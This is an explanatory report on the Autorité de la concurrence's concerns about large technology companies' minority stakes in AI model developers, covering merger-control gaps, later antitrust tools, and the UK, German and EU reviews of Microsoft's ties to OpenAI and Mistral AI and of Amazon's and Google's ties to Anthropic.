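# France's competition authority on Microsoft, Nvidia and other big technology companies' minority stakes in AI start-ups

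## The June 2024 opinion and the harms it sees in minority stakes

On 28 June 2024, the Autorité de la concurrence, France's independent competition authority, published *Opinion 24-A-05*, an analysis of competition in generative artificial intelligence (AI), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Part of the opinion concerns a type of deal that had become common in the industry, in which a large technology company takes a minority stake in a start-up that trains AI models and the two companies also sign a partnership. For example, the start-up may run its models on the investor's computers, or the investor may build those models into its own products. Microsoft had such an arrangement with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google each had one with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Autorité argues that these deals can weaken competition and that competition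 authorities rarely examine them in advance.

A minority stake is a holding of less than half of a company's capital, and it usually does not give the holder control. In French and EU law, control means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company's strategy. A shareholder with 30% of the capital can have control if, for example, other rights let it veto the company's main decisions. Merger control requires a competition authority's approval before the completion of a deal that changes who controls a company, so an investor that does not acquire control has nothing to notify, even if it invests billions. The requirement applies only when revenues exceed certain levels, called notification thresholds. Deals above the EU thresholds go to the European Commission, and the Autorité handles those that exceed only the French ones, as its head of investigations told the Assemblée nationale,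 the lower house of the French parliament, in May 2026.

### An inquiry on the Autorité's own initiative

The Autorité opened this inquiry on its own initiative on 8 February 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT's public release. It used the general power to issue opinions that it has had since its creation in 2009. It wanted to know how the major digital companies were consolidating their power in the upstream part of the industry, where developers design and train models, or using that power to expand. The European Commission had already asked for contributions on generative AI on 9 January, and the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into AI investments and partnerships on 25 January.

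The Autorité held a public consultation until 22 March, with specific questions about minority investments. Around 40 companies and other interested parties replied, along with 10 associations. The Autorité's staff also interviewed companies, government departments and foreign competition authorities. At the hearing on 29 May, the Autorité heard Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI (a French model developer), the telecoms company Orange, the start-up association France Digitale and the French government's enterprise directorate. The list of those heard that day does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon.

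In this advisory opinion, the Autorité does not accuse anyone of breaking the law or rule on whether the practices it describes are lawful. The harms below are risks for authorities to watch for, and the Autorité did not have to prove them as it would in a decision against a company.

### Why start-ups take the money

Training a large model requires thousands of specialised chips running at once. One company told the Autorité that training a state-of-the-art model, which then had about 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), took 1,000 to 2,000 graphics processors a few weeks. The opinion cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost over $4 million to train and GPT-4 over $78 million. Developers have to spend such sums repeatedly to keep their models competitive, and every answer to a user also takes computing time. In *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), its later opinion on AI agents,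 the Autorité found that answering users can cost far more in total than training.

Companies in the sector raised about $4 billion in 2022 and over $22 billion in 2023, even though start-up investment worldwide fell by 38% in 2023. More than 70% of the money went to developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on.

AI developers need chips as well as money. Apart from a few companies with large data centres of their own, they have to rent computing power from cloud providers, and the three leading providers in France are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each of them can offer a start-up money, computing power and a route to customers in a single agreement, which a venture capital fund cannot. The Autorité writes that investments and partnerships "are not problematic per se", that they give start-ups resources to innovate and investors access to new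 technology, and that they are "essential to the development of the AI sector".

### The harms

The first harm the Autorité lists comes from a financial incentive. An investor that competes with a start-up it partly owns has a claim on some of the start-up's earnings, so taking customers from the start-up reduces what the investor earns from its stake.

In an invented example, company A sells an AI assistant and owns 30% of company B, which sells a rival one. A is considering a price cut that would win it 100,000 customers, all from B, and each customer is worth €100 a year in profit to whichever company serves them. A would gain €10 million a year from the new customers, but its existing customers would pay it €8 million less. Without the stake, A would come out €2 million ahead and cut its price. With the stake, it would also bear 30% of B's €10 million loss, or €3 million, and end up €1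 million worse off. A therefore decides against the price cut, without anyone there having influenced B or even spoken to it.

In this example, the price cut is no longer profitable for A once its stake in B passes 20%. The result also depends on how closely the two companies compete. If only half of the new customers came from B, A's share of B's loss would be €1.5 million and the cut would be profitable again.

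The Autorité gives no such calculation for any AI company and relies here on economic reasoning. But it had acted on a similar concern in another industry. In 2022 Inovie, a group of medical laboratories, wanted to buy a laboratory company in Guadeloupe and Saint-Martin and also a non-controlling stake in that company's only private competitor. The Autorité considered the stake likely to harm competition, and Inovie promised to buy no shares in the competitor for ten years. The effect should be strongest in a local market like that one, which had two private players, whereas generative AI in 2024 had many more.

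A partnership can also remove a competitor, because a company that can put its partner's model into its products has less reason to train its own. The market may then end up with one developer where it could have had two. The Autorité observed that Microsoft, working with the chip designer Nvidia, trained a language model with 530 billion parameters in 2021. After investing in OpenAI, Microsoft seemed to turn to small models, and it used OpenAI's models in most of its Copilot assistants. The timing weakens the link between the investment and this shift, since Microsoft had first invested in OpenAI in 2019, two years before it trained the large model. The shift was also not permanent, as by July 2026 the Autorité was describing a new range of Microsoft's own models, intended to cover its users' various needs.

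Other harms, which economists call vertical effects, arise between suppliers and customers. An investor that buys AI models has a reason to buy from the start-up it partly owns, because some of the price comes back to it. Rival developers then lose a large customer even if their models are better. Likewise, if a developer commits to one cloud provider, the other providers lose its business, and if its model is popular, they may also lose customers who want to use it. Several respondents feared that exclusive contracts would leave developers wholly dependent on one provider for both computing power and access to customers. The Autorité adds that a large investment worsens this lock-in by giving the provider influence over the developer.

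Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time, although the Autorité did not measure how this affected competition. It later listed Google and Amazon among OpenAI's suppliers of computing power, so the exclusivity did not last.

An investor may also learn things about the start-up that a competitor should not know. The Autorité mentions business plans, current prices, the settings a developer uses in training and how it cleans its data. With that knowledge, the investor can anticipate the start-up's next move and adjust its own, and the two may compete less hard without ever agreeing to. The investor's rivals are also exposed if they use the start-up's model. One respondent warned that, without robust safeguards, a cloud provider could see those rivals' prompts, the model's responses and the rivals' plans for new products. The Autorité reports no case in which an investor obtained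 or used such information.

The risk of coordination grows when stakes overlap. Microsoft had invested in both OpenAI and Mistral AI, which compete with each other, while Amazon and Google, which compete in cloud services, had both invested in Anthropic. An investor with holdings in several rivals could steer their strategies so that they avoid hurting one another, or favour one of them with scarce computing power. When two large companies invest in the same start-up, each has some interest in its success and may learn about the other through it. These harms are inferred from economic reasoning and from the comments of one respondent, who spoke of conflicts of interest and added that much depends on the investor's rights. The size of the stake should matter too. Microsoft's investment in Mistral AI was a €15 million bond convertible into shares, in a company worth almost €6 billion by June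 2024. A holding that small would barely change Microsoft's financial incentives, so any influence would have to come from the partnership between the two companies.

The Autorité's last example is the AI start-up Inflection. Microsoft was among the investors who put $1.3 billion into it in June 2023, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's co-founders and most of its 70 staff. A start-up that loses its team may stop competing even though nobody has bought it, and the hiring had already led to discussion of whether such a move amounts to a merger.

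Respondents to the consultation had broader worries. One wrote that large companies' investments, even minority ones, shut competitors out of the market, and that Microsoft was using its strength in related markets to protect its position in generative AI. The Autorité does not name this respondent, but the complaint is about harm to smaller players in office collaboration software and search engines. That suggests a competitor of Microsoft, so the complaint deserves some caution. Another respondent wrote that the agreements help start-ups obtain essential resources in the short term but could leave them dependent on the partner's chips or infrastructure. The partner's cloud could become the only place to obtain certain models, especially if the minority stake turned into a majority stake or a full acquisition.

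None of these concerns rests on a measured effect on prices, quality or innovation. The Autorité partly explains this by saying that competition authorities have "no clear information on the conditions of the agreements", and it therefore proposes more disclosure. The terms of the agreements could confirm a harm, but they could also show that an investor has no means of causing it.

### Could scrutiny cut off the funding?

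Closer scrutiny of minority stakes could also do harm, and the Autorité's own findings support much of that argument. Only a few large companies can afford to invest at the necessary scale. The four companies that the Autorité profiles as the main developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, had all taken money from at least one of them. The opinion also cites the European Court of Auditors on the low level of private AI investment in Europe. If investors came to expect a long review of every stake, some might not invest, and a developer that needs new chips every few months could fall behind while it waited. It might then close, or sell itself outright to the kind of company whose influence the authorities wanted to limit.

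Most of the Autorité's recommendations need no new law, and it does not propose to ban minority stakes or to require approval for all of them. The stricter form of its disclosure proposal would cover only potentially problematic deals, to avoid a "disproportionate administrative burden" on companies and the Commission.

The Autorité does not say where a start-up would find the money if an authority objected to a stake. It wants Europe to invest more in public supercomputers, which could replace part of what big technology companies provide, but it concedes that these machines are far smaller than those behind the largest models and are not suited to answering users' requests day to day. A planned extension of Jean Zay, the French public supercomputer, was to add 1,456 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Meta was aiming for 350,000 by the end of 2024. The Autorité names some model developers active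 in France with no apparent investment from a major digital company, such as LightOn and Eleven Labs, so it was possible to do without that investment, at least outside the leading group of developers.

### What the Autorité has said since

In October 2024 the competition authorities of the G7 countries met in Rome and adopted a joint communiqué on digital competition. According to the Autorité, the main concerns they discussed included barriers to entry and the concentration of essential inputs.

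The Autorité directly addressed stakes again on 17 July 2026, in its opinion on AI agents, which are AI tools that can plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy. It had again opened the inquiry on its own initiative. In the English summary, *AI agents*, it calls for "particular vigilance" over "equity investments made by major digital companies in competing AI agent developers" and over partnerships between these companies. This wording is narrower than in 2024, when the concern covered stakes in innovative companies generally. The Autorité also states that it does not prejudge any future enforcement action.

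Market figures in the same opinion lend the recommendation some support. The three leading companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, together held more than 84% of the AI agents sector worldwide in May 2026. Google had invested in Anthropic in 2023, so one leading company had put money into another, as in the invented example above. Yet the Autorité also observes that OpenAI and Anthropic reached their positions without controlling the whole chain of production, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that investment by the giants would keep start-ups small. The Autorité found partnerships as common among agent developers as it had among model developers in 2024. It calls those that supply computing power crucial, because a company without enough capacity can neither train a model properly nor serve many users at once.

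In its annual report, published in August 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence (2026) warned that a few companies' hold on data, computing power, cloud infrastructure, energy and talent could shape markets for a long time. At the Autorité's initiative, the G7 competition authorities discussed this in Paris on 4 December 2026, at a summit on the key inputs for AI. The Autorité hosted the summit with the economy ministry's competition and consumer directorate. *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026), the Autorité's short notice of the meeting, does not mention minority stakes.

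## Why such deals can escape merger control, and what else can reach them

A large technology company's stake in an AI start-up can avoid prior review for three reasons. The stake may not give the investor control, the start-up may earn too little to meet the notification thresholds, or the authorities may not know what the two companies agreed. A change in the law can solve one of these problems without solving the others.

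Suppose a large cloud provider, which also sells an AI assistant, buys 15% of a start-up that trains AI models. The investor may send an observer to the start-up's board meetings, and the observer can read the board's papers but cannot vote. The start-up agrees to use only the investor's cloud for five years. The start-up earns €10 million a year in France.

### When a small stake gives control

With a 15% stake, the investor cannot outvote the other shareholders, and its observer cannot vote, so those facts alone do not give it the decisive influence that amounts to control. But the Autorité looks at all of an investor's rights and links together, and several of them can turn a small stake into control.

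A veto over the budget or the business plan can give a minority shareholder control, because the managers then cannot settle the company's strategy without that shareholder's agreement. Minority shareholders often have vetoes that only protect their money, for example against a change in the company's statutes, but these do not give control. A right to appoint some of the company's executives can also give control, as can a special agreement among the shareholders.

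The Autorité also considers who the other owners are. If they are all financial investors, the only active shareholder from the industry may in practice have control. The Autorité looks at exclusive commercial contracts too, and for generative AI it singles out those for cloud services and sales channels. The five-year cloud contract in the invented deal therefore counts as evidence. If venture capital funds held the other 85%, an authority could argue that there is decisive influence, but this would be hard to show because a company that must rent its computers from one supplier can still decide what to build and whom to sell it to.

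In exceptional cases, a company can have decisive influence over another without owning any of its shares. In 1991 the Conseil de la concurrence, the Autorité's predecessor, examined the razor maker Gillette's links with Eemland, the owner of the rival Wilkinson brand. Gillette held bonds convertible into Eemland shares. The bonds gave it no votes, but it also had agreements that let it influence Wilkinson's commercial policy. The Conseil concluded that Gillette had decisive influence and that the deal should be treated as a merger. Microsoft also invested in Mistral AI through a convertible bond, but the Gillette opinion does not mean that every such investment is a merger, because the Conseil also relied on the agreements.

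Companies have to make this assessment themselves. If they wrongly decide that a deal gives no control and do not notify it, the Autorité can impose a fine of up to 5% of the revenue of the company that should have notified.

In a July 2014 white paper, the European Commission proposed that companies inform it when they bought a minority stake, short of control, in a competitor or in a company above or below them in the supply chain. The proposal covered stakes of around 20% or more, and stakes between 5% and around 20% that came with an additional factor, such as a de facto blocking minority, a board seat or access to the target's commercially sensitive information. The invented deal would probably have qualified, since the start-up is both a customer and a competitor of the investor, and the observer reads the board's papers. In 2015 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner,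 doubted that the concern about such stakes justified the procedural burden, and the Commission eventually shelved the plan.

### When the start-up earns too little

If the investor also obtains the right to appoint the start-up's management, and thereby gains sole control, the deal could still go ahead without approval. French law requires notification only if the companies' combined worldwide revenue exceeds one threshold and at least two of them each exceed a second threshold in France. The investor counts as one company however large it is, and the start-up's revenue of €10 million is far too low to meet the second threshold. The law does not consider the start-up's value, although investors may value a young AI company at billions before it earns much.

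In June 2024 the Autorité thought that Article 22 of the EU merger regulation could deal with this problem. Article 22 lets a national authority ask the Commission to review a merger without an EU dimension. In 2021 the Commission issued guidance encouraging such requests even for deals below the requesting country's own thresholds. France made one that year about the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, an American developer of cancer blood tests with no revenue in the EU. The Commission took the case and prohibited the merger in 2022.

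The Autorité called the guidance an appropriate response to harmful deals that escape national control. It added that the matter would need rethinking if the EU Court of Justice followed Advocate General Emiliou, who had advised in March 2024 that Article 22 did not allow such referrals. The Court followed him on 3 September 2024, a little over two months after the Autorité's opinion. It ruled in *Illumina/Grail* that a country with its own merger control cannot refer a deal that its authority has no power to review, and it annulled the Commission's decisions to take the case.

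An authority can still refer a deal that national law allows it to review, including through a call-in power. Italy's authority used such a power to refer Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai. The Autorité had no call-in power, so it could no longer use Article 22 for deals below the French thresholds.

France then raised those thresholds through an Act of 26 May 2026 on simplifying economic life, which amended the Commercial Code. The new levels apply to deals filed from 1 September 2026, according to *Merger Control 2026* (Idri and Relange, 2026). Combined worldwide revenue must now exceed €250 million, up from €150 million, and at least two of the companies must each earn more than €80 million in France, up from €50 million, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026). A start-up with €60 million in French revenue would therefore no longer meet the French revenue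 threshold.

The Autorité had asked for this change, pointing out that the general thresholds dated from 2004 and that cumulative inflation had reached almost 40% by December 2023. The increase is larger than that, at 67% for worldwide revenue and 60% for French revenue. The Autorité expected notifications to fall by as much as 30%, according to MLex's *New merger thresholds in France welcomed by national watchdog* (2026). The Autorité wants to use the time saved on the most problematic deals and on predatory acquisitions, in which an established company buys a promising rival to neutralise it or take over its innovation.

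The Act did not create a call-in power. In April 2026 the Autorité was still working on a "targeted" one for problematic mergers below the new thresholds. It had consulted companies on the idea in 2025, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Get set for increased French merger control thresholds* (2026). Its proposed version combined a revenue criterion with a test of whether the merger threatens to significantly affect competition in France. Another option was a new notification duty, and a third required no legislation.

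The call-in power was still not in force in early December 2026. In June, after the Act had passed, its contours and timing were still "highly uncertain", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *France Raises Merger Control Notification Thresholds*. *Concurrence vs. souveraineté* (Delaunay and Portmann, 2026), a magazine round table published in October, mentions an "extension" of the Autorité's call-in power but cites no legal text for it. On 25 November, the government presented a 52-article bill adapting French law to EU law. Parliament had still not adopted the previous such bill, according to actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*, so any call-in provision in the new one could take a long time to become law.

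If France adopts the power in the form the Autorité described, it could cover the version of the invented deal in which the investor appoints the management. Without that right, the investor has a 15% stake and no control, so there is no merger to call in. To review such a stake in advance, France would also have to change what counts as a merger. Germany and the United Kingdom already use looser tests than decisive influence.

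### When the authorities do not know the terms

The size of a stake is often public, but vetoes, exclusivity clauses and rights to information are usually in confidential contracts. Without seeing these contracts, an authority cannot easily check a company's conclusion that it does not control the start-up. The Autorité also observes that an investor may have a larger role than its formal rights alone would give it. It gives the example of Microsoft, which was involved in the changes to OpenAI's governance in November 2023 although it had no formal decision-making power there.

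The Autorité's remedy, in proposal 10 of its opinion, relies on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that sets duties for the largest digital platforms, or gatekeepers. Under Article 14, a gatekeeper must tell the Commission about any merger it plans in the digital sector, even if merger control rules don't require it to notify the deal. The Autorité proposed that the Commission add a question to the Article 14 form about the gatekeeper's minority stakes in the same sector as the company it is buying. The Commission could do this without new legislation.

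The change would not reveal the hypothetical deal when the investor made it. A stake without control is not a merger, so Article 14 would not apply until the investor planned to take control of another company in the sector, possibly years later. It would not apply at all to an investor that was not a gatekeeper, such as Nvidia when the opinion was published. The proposal would still help the Commission see how a gatekeeper's holdings relate to one another.

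The stricter option is to amend Article 14 so that gatekeepers must systematically report minority stakes in any sector, including AI. The Autorité suggests limiting this duty with conditions like those of the 2014 plan, and possibly asking about exclusivity agreements. If the investor in the invented deal were a gatekeeper, it would then have to report the deal to the Commission because of the observer's access to information. Reporting would not give the Commission power to block the deal, but the information could help it apply the bans on anticompetitive agreements and abuse of dominance.

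The Commission does not appear to have acted on either idea. In May 2026 Umberto Berkani, the Autorité's head of investigations, told the Assemblée nationale that the Commission was considering whether to extend the DMA to new platforms or to sectors such as cloud computing. An extension would bring more companies or services under the law, but would not by itself require anyone to report a minority stake.

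The Autorité would also need staff to study any further disclosures. It has a little over 120 people in its investigation services and had lost the equivalent of five full-time posts in two years, Berkani said. It has powers to investigate under the DMA but has never had the means to use them, so it passes relevant information to the Commission.

### What can reach a deal already made

A deal that needed no approval must still comply with Article 101 of the EU treaty, which bans anticompetitive agreements, and Article 102, which bans abuse of a dominant position. Berkani told the deputies that these rules already cover partnerships that harm competition.

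The Court of Justice applied this reasoning to a minority stake in 1987. The tobacco company Philip Morris had bought a stake in its competitor Rothmans International, and the Commission had accepted the deal after Philip Morris agreed to limits on its role. Two other tobacco companies challenged that decision. The Court ruled that buying a stake in a competitor is not in itself anticompetitive, but that it may serve as "an instrument for influencing the commercial conduct of the companies in question". This could happen if the investor gained control of the competitor's commercial conduct, or if the agreement provided for commercial cooperation or let the investor take effective control later. The Court rejected the challenge, so it did not find that Philip Morris's stake broke the law.

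Article 101 is probably the more promising basis for challenging the hypothetical deal. The cloud contract is an agreement, and it provides for the kind of commercial cooperation that concerned the Court. An authority would still have to show that the agreement restricts competition, but not that the investor is dominant.

Dominance could be difficult to prove in this industry because, as Berkani explained, it is hard to show that any one company is dominant when three share 80% of a market. In its 2024 opinion, the Autorité thought it premature to draw firm conclusions about market power in generative AI. It suggested that companies investing in the same start-up might be jointly dominant if ties between them led to a common policy on the market. Since Amazon and Google compete for cloud customers, their stakes in Anthropic would not be enough to prove a common policy. French law also prohibits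 abuse of economic dependence, which can be established without proving dominance and might fit the case of a start-up that relies on one cloud provider.

The Court's *Towercast* judgment of 16 March 2023 concerns full acquisitions. TDF, which transmits television broadcasts in France, bought a smaller competitor, Itas, in 2016. The deal was below the thresholds, and no authority reviewed it in advance. Another competitor, Towercast, complained to the Autorité, which dismissed the complaint. On appeal, a Paris court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 102 could apply to the deal. The Court said it could, even if no authority had referred the deal under Article 22. To breach Article 102, the purchase must substantially impede competition, leaving only companies whose behaviour depends on the dominant buyer. Strengthening the buyer's position is not enough.

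The Autorité extended this reasoning to Article 101 on 2 May 2024, in a decision on rendering, the processing of animal carcasses and by-products. Its investigators accused three companies, Akiolis, Saria and Verdannet, of dividing up territory, ultimately by selling parts of their businesses to one another. The companies argued that *Towercast* covered only abuse of dominance and that the Autorité had to identify an anticompetitive practice separate from the mergers. The Autorité held that it could also use Article 101 to examine mergers below the thresholds. This was the first time it had examined such mergers under the antitrust rules. It then dismissed the case, so the decision gives no example of a merger that broke Article 101.

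In 2025, the Autorité fined Doctolib, a French platform for booking medical appointments, €4.6 million for abuse of dominance (*Rapport annuel 2025*, 2026). The law firm Willkie (2026) cites the case as an example of Article 102 applied to a deal below the merger control thresholds, Doctolib's purchase of its main competitor, MonDocteur, in July 2018. Most of the fine was for exclusivity clauses and the tying of one service to another. Only €50,000 was for the purchase, because the Autorité took into account how unclear the law had been before *Towercast*. The case is a weak precedent against a 15% stake held by one of several large cloud providers, because Doctolib was dominant and had bought the whole of its rival.

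A stake can also come under review when its holder later makes another purchase that needs merger approval. When the supermarket group Carrefour merged with Promodès, the Commission examined Carrefour's existing 42% stake in a company that controlled the rival chain Cora, and Carrefour promised to sell it. The Autorité took a similar approach to Inovie's planned stake in a competing laboratory.

### The complaint about legal uncertainty

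Companies value the certainty that thresholds give them. Alexia Delahousse, legal director of the French financial company Qonto, told the round table that Qonto was quite happy to be below them because it could complete acquisitions fairly quickly. After-the-fact control takes away some of that certainty. Doctolib learned more than seven years after buying MonDocteur that the purchase had been unlawful. A buyer cannot easily undo a purchase once it has absorbed the company, and a start-up's founders may find it harder to sell if buyers fear a later case.

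The Autorité replies that the power it wants would be targeted and that it is trying to minimise legal uncertainty. It can also point out that the new thresholds spare many companies a notification. Whether companies end up with more certainty depends on details that France has not settled. A buyer could learn where it stands sooner under a call-in power with clear criteria and a short deadline than through an investigation under Article 102. But the Autorité also wants to be able to examine completed deals, and it could still use the antitrust rules if it had a call-in power. In November 2026, Option Finance introduced an interview with the Autorité's president by warning that companies were no longer safe from later checks, despite the higher thresholds.

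The complaint is weaker for minority stakes. Since the *Philip Morris* judgment, an investor that stays short of control has had notice that its agreements with a competitor can still break the law. It can reduce that risk when negotiating the deal. In the invented case, the investor could keep its 15% stake and give up the board observer and the exclusive cloud contract.

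## Stakes in model developers: Microsoft in OpenAI and Mistral AI, Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Between 2023 and 2025, the German, British and EU competition authorities examined the main deals between big technology companies and model developers. They blocked none and imposed no conditions. Their reasons differed, and some depended on how little business the developers had in Europe at the time.

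### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Another investment in October 2024 brought the total to more than $13 billion. These figures come from *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision in which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) closed its inquiry into the partnership.

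A non-profit organisation controlled OpenAI, and investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of their investment. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received an exclusive licence to its intellectual property, with some exceptions. The two companies also shared revenue from the technology. Microsoft's formal power was small compared with these commercial ties. Its vetoes mostly protected its investment. Under the 2019 and 2021 agreements, it could appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements omitted that right.

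On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft learned of the decision less than an hour before the public announcement. Two days later Microsoft said it had hired Altman to run a new research lab, and most of OpenAI's staff then threatened to move to Microsoft too. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change.

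The Autorité de la concurrence saw the crisis as a sign that Microsoft's influence went beyond its formal rights. It quoted Microsoft's chief executive, who had said of OpenAI, "We are below them, above them, around them." Andreas Mundt, head of Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had already warned in September 2023 that some AI partnerships could be "mergers in all but name".

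The Bundeskartellamt examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in 2023. Under German law, a deal can count as a merger if it gives one company material competitive influence over another, even without control. The Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* dates this influence to 2019, or to 2021 at the latest, so the partnership counted as a merger. But Microsoft had to notify it only if OpenAI had substantial activities in Germany, and OpenAI had none until 2023. A stronger link could have created a new duty to notify, but the authority did not think the 2023 agreements had increased Microsoft's influence.

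The European Commission asked whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, which is a stricter test. In April 2024, *Microsoft's $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* (Stolton, 2024) reported from unnamed sources that the Commission would not open a formal investigation. Margrethe Vestager confirmed that September, at an online seminar organised by the Autorité, that the Commission had decided over the summer that Microsoft did not control OpenAI (Vestager, 2024, *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI*). She added that the investments did not call for merger review as long as OpenAI stayed independent and could choose other partners. Whether OpenAI met that condition was open to question at the time, because Microsoft was still its exclusive cloud provider.

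British law recognises three levels of control. From lowest to highest, they are material influence, which is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy; de facto control, which is the ability to determine that policy; and a controlling interest. Moving up a level can count as a new merger. The CMA found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft accepted this. It was too late to review that step, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

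Some of the evidence suggested that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. OpenAI needed ever more computing power, and the CMA found that Microsoft could use its position as supplier to put significant pressure on OpenAI. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft did not even have material influence. In September 2024 it made a new submission about Microsoft's position in five critical inputs, with examples of how Microsoft had used that position. The CMA removed the details from the published decision to protect business secrets.

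Other evidence showed OpenAI acting against Microsoft's interests or without its help. It made an agreement with Apple and raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, much of it from other investors. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity. OpenAI could now buy new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it, and could build its own for research and training. On the 2023 crisis, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced events but had not driven them. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board, and Microsoft did not have the final say on the new directors.

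The CMA therefore concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but not control. It gave particular weight to recent changes that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft, some of which came more than a year after the inquiry opened. The result might have been different if the CMA had decided a year earlier. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal*, the campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the CMA had been "defanged" and pointed to the British government's call for regulators to support growth. The CMA stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns, because it had not assessed them.

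Microsoft's influence met both the German and British tests. Neither led to a full review, because Microsoft gained its influence when OpenAI had little or no business in either country. The CMA saw no reason to investigate in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the United Kingdom. By the time ChatGPT had made OpenAI important, Microsoft had held its influence for several years. If France adopted a looser test, it would have the same problem unless the Autorité could also review a deal after the start-up had grown.

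In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a stated social purpose. OpenAI's non-profit kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft held roughly 27% of the corporation, worth about $135 billion. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 but lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

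The restructuring loosened OpenAI's tie to Microsoft's cloud but strengthened Microsoft's financial incentive by removing the cap on its returns. In the hypothetical example, company A's price cut stops being profitable when its stake reaches 20%. Microsoft's stake is 27%, but unlike A, Microsoft could also win customers from other rivals.

### Microsoft and Mistral AI

Microsoft's investment in Mistral AI, announced in February 2024, was far smaller than its investment in OpenAI. Microsoft bought €15 million of a €120 million bond issue, and the bonds were to convert into shares at a future funding round. Mistral agreed to use some computing power on Azure and to offer its main commercial models there.

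Microsoft's €15 million investment would be about 0.25% of Mistral at the company's June 2024 valuation of almost €6 billion. Microsoft's actual share may have been slightly higher, because convertible bonds often convert into shares at a discount. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) uses an earlier valuation of about $2 billion, which gives a share of about 0.8%.

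The Autorité cited Microsoft's investments in Mistral AI and OpenAI as an example of stakes in competing developers. It did not examine whether a holding as small as the one in Mistral AI could affect Microsoft's behaviour.

In May 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft did not have material influence over Mistral. Microsoft had no board seat and no special votes or vetoes. Azure supplied a fairly small part of Mistral's computing power, and Mistral could sell its models through other companies, including Amazon. But the CMA said a cloud or distribution contract could give material influence in other cases, if it made the developer dependent on its partner.

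Some observers thought the CMA should never have taken up the case. A lobbyist for the Startup Coalition called it "a real reach" in Gemmell's (2024) *Microsoft partnership with France's Mistral AI won't face British antitrust probe*. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticises the CMA for applying a very broad test of material influence. The criticism is fair for this deal, which gave Microsoft little power, but a test that ignored contracts would miss the main way a cloud provider can influence a developer.

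Under the bond's terms, Microsoft should have become a shareholder through Mistral's June 2024 funding round. In September 2025 Mistral raised another €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. If Microsoft kept its shares and bought no more, that round alone would have reduced a 0.25% holding to about 0.21%.

A holding this small does little to link the interests of the two rivals. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI and 0.25% of Mistral, so if a customer worth €100 a year in profit leaves Mistral for OpenAI, Microsoft gains €27 through its OpenAI stake and loses €0.25 through its Mistral stake. It therefore has almost no financial reason to protect Mistral, but it has one to favour OpenAI, for example by giving Mistral less computing capacity or a less visible place on Azure. Had Microsoft done so in 2024, Mistral could have turned to its other suppliers and sales channels. If an authority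 made Microsoft sell its Mistral shares, the incentive to favour OpenAI and the Azure contract would both remain.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic through notes convertible into non-voting shares, with $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024. Anthropic made Amazon its primary cloud provider, agreed to use Amazon's own AI chips and offered its models to Amazon's cloud customers. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes the supply and distribution agreements as non-exclusive.

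Google invested $2 billion in Anthropic in 2023 for a stake of about 10%, according to press reports cited by the Autorité. It also received non-voting shares and notes convertible into more of them. Google supplied Anthropic with computing power and distributed the start-up's models, again without exclusivity.

Both investors also obtained the right to consult with Anthropic's management and advise it on significant business issues. According to the CMA's summary, Amazon also had the right to hear first about any possible change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. This would not let Amazon stop a sale, but a rival might hesitate to prepare a bid if it knew Amazon could respond with its own.

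Google's rights are an example of the lack of information that worried the Autorité. They were in a side letter, a separate agreement first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them only 18 months later, in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's deal with Anthropic, according to its *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

The agreements also lend some support to the Autorité's concern about competitors investing in the same developer. Anthropic was helping Amazon develop future chips while running its models on Google's, which meant it could learn about both companies' plans. The CMA did not report that Anthropic had passed such information between them.

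The CMA could review a merger only if the target's UK revenue exceeded £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the United Kingdom. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's investment in Anthropic met neither condition, so it did not take up the deal or decide whether Amazon had material influence. A fast-growing developer can pass £70 million in UK revenue within a few years, so a later investment may qualify for review.

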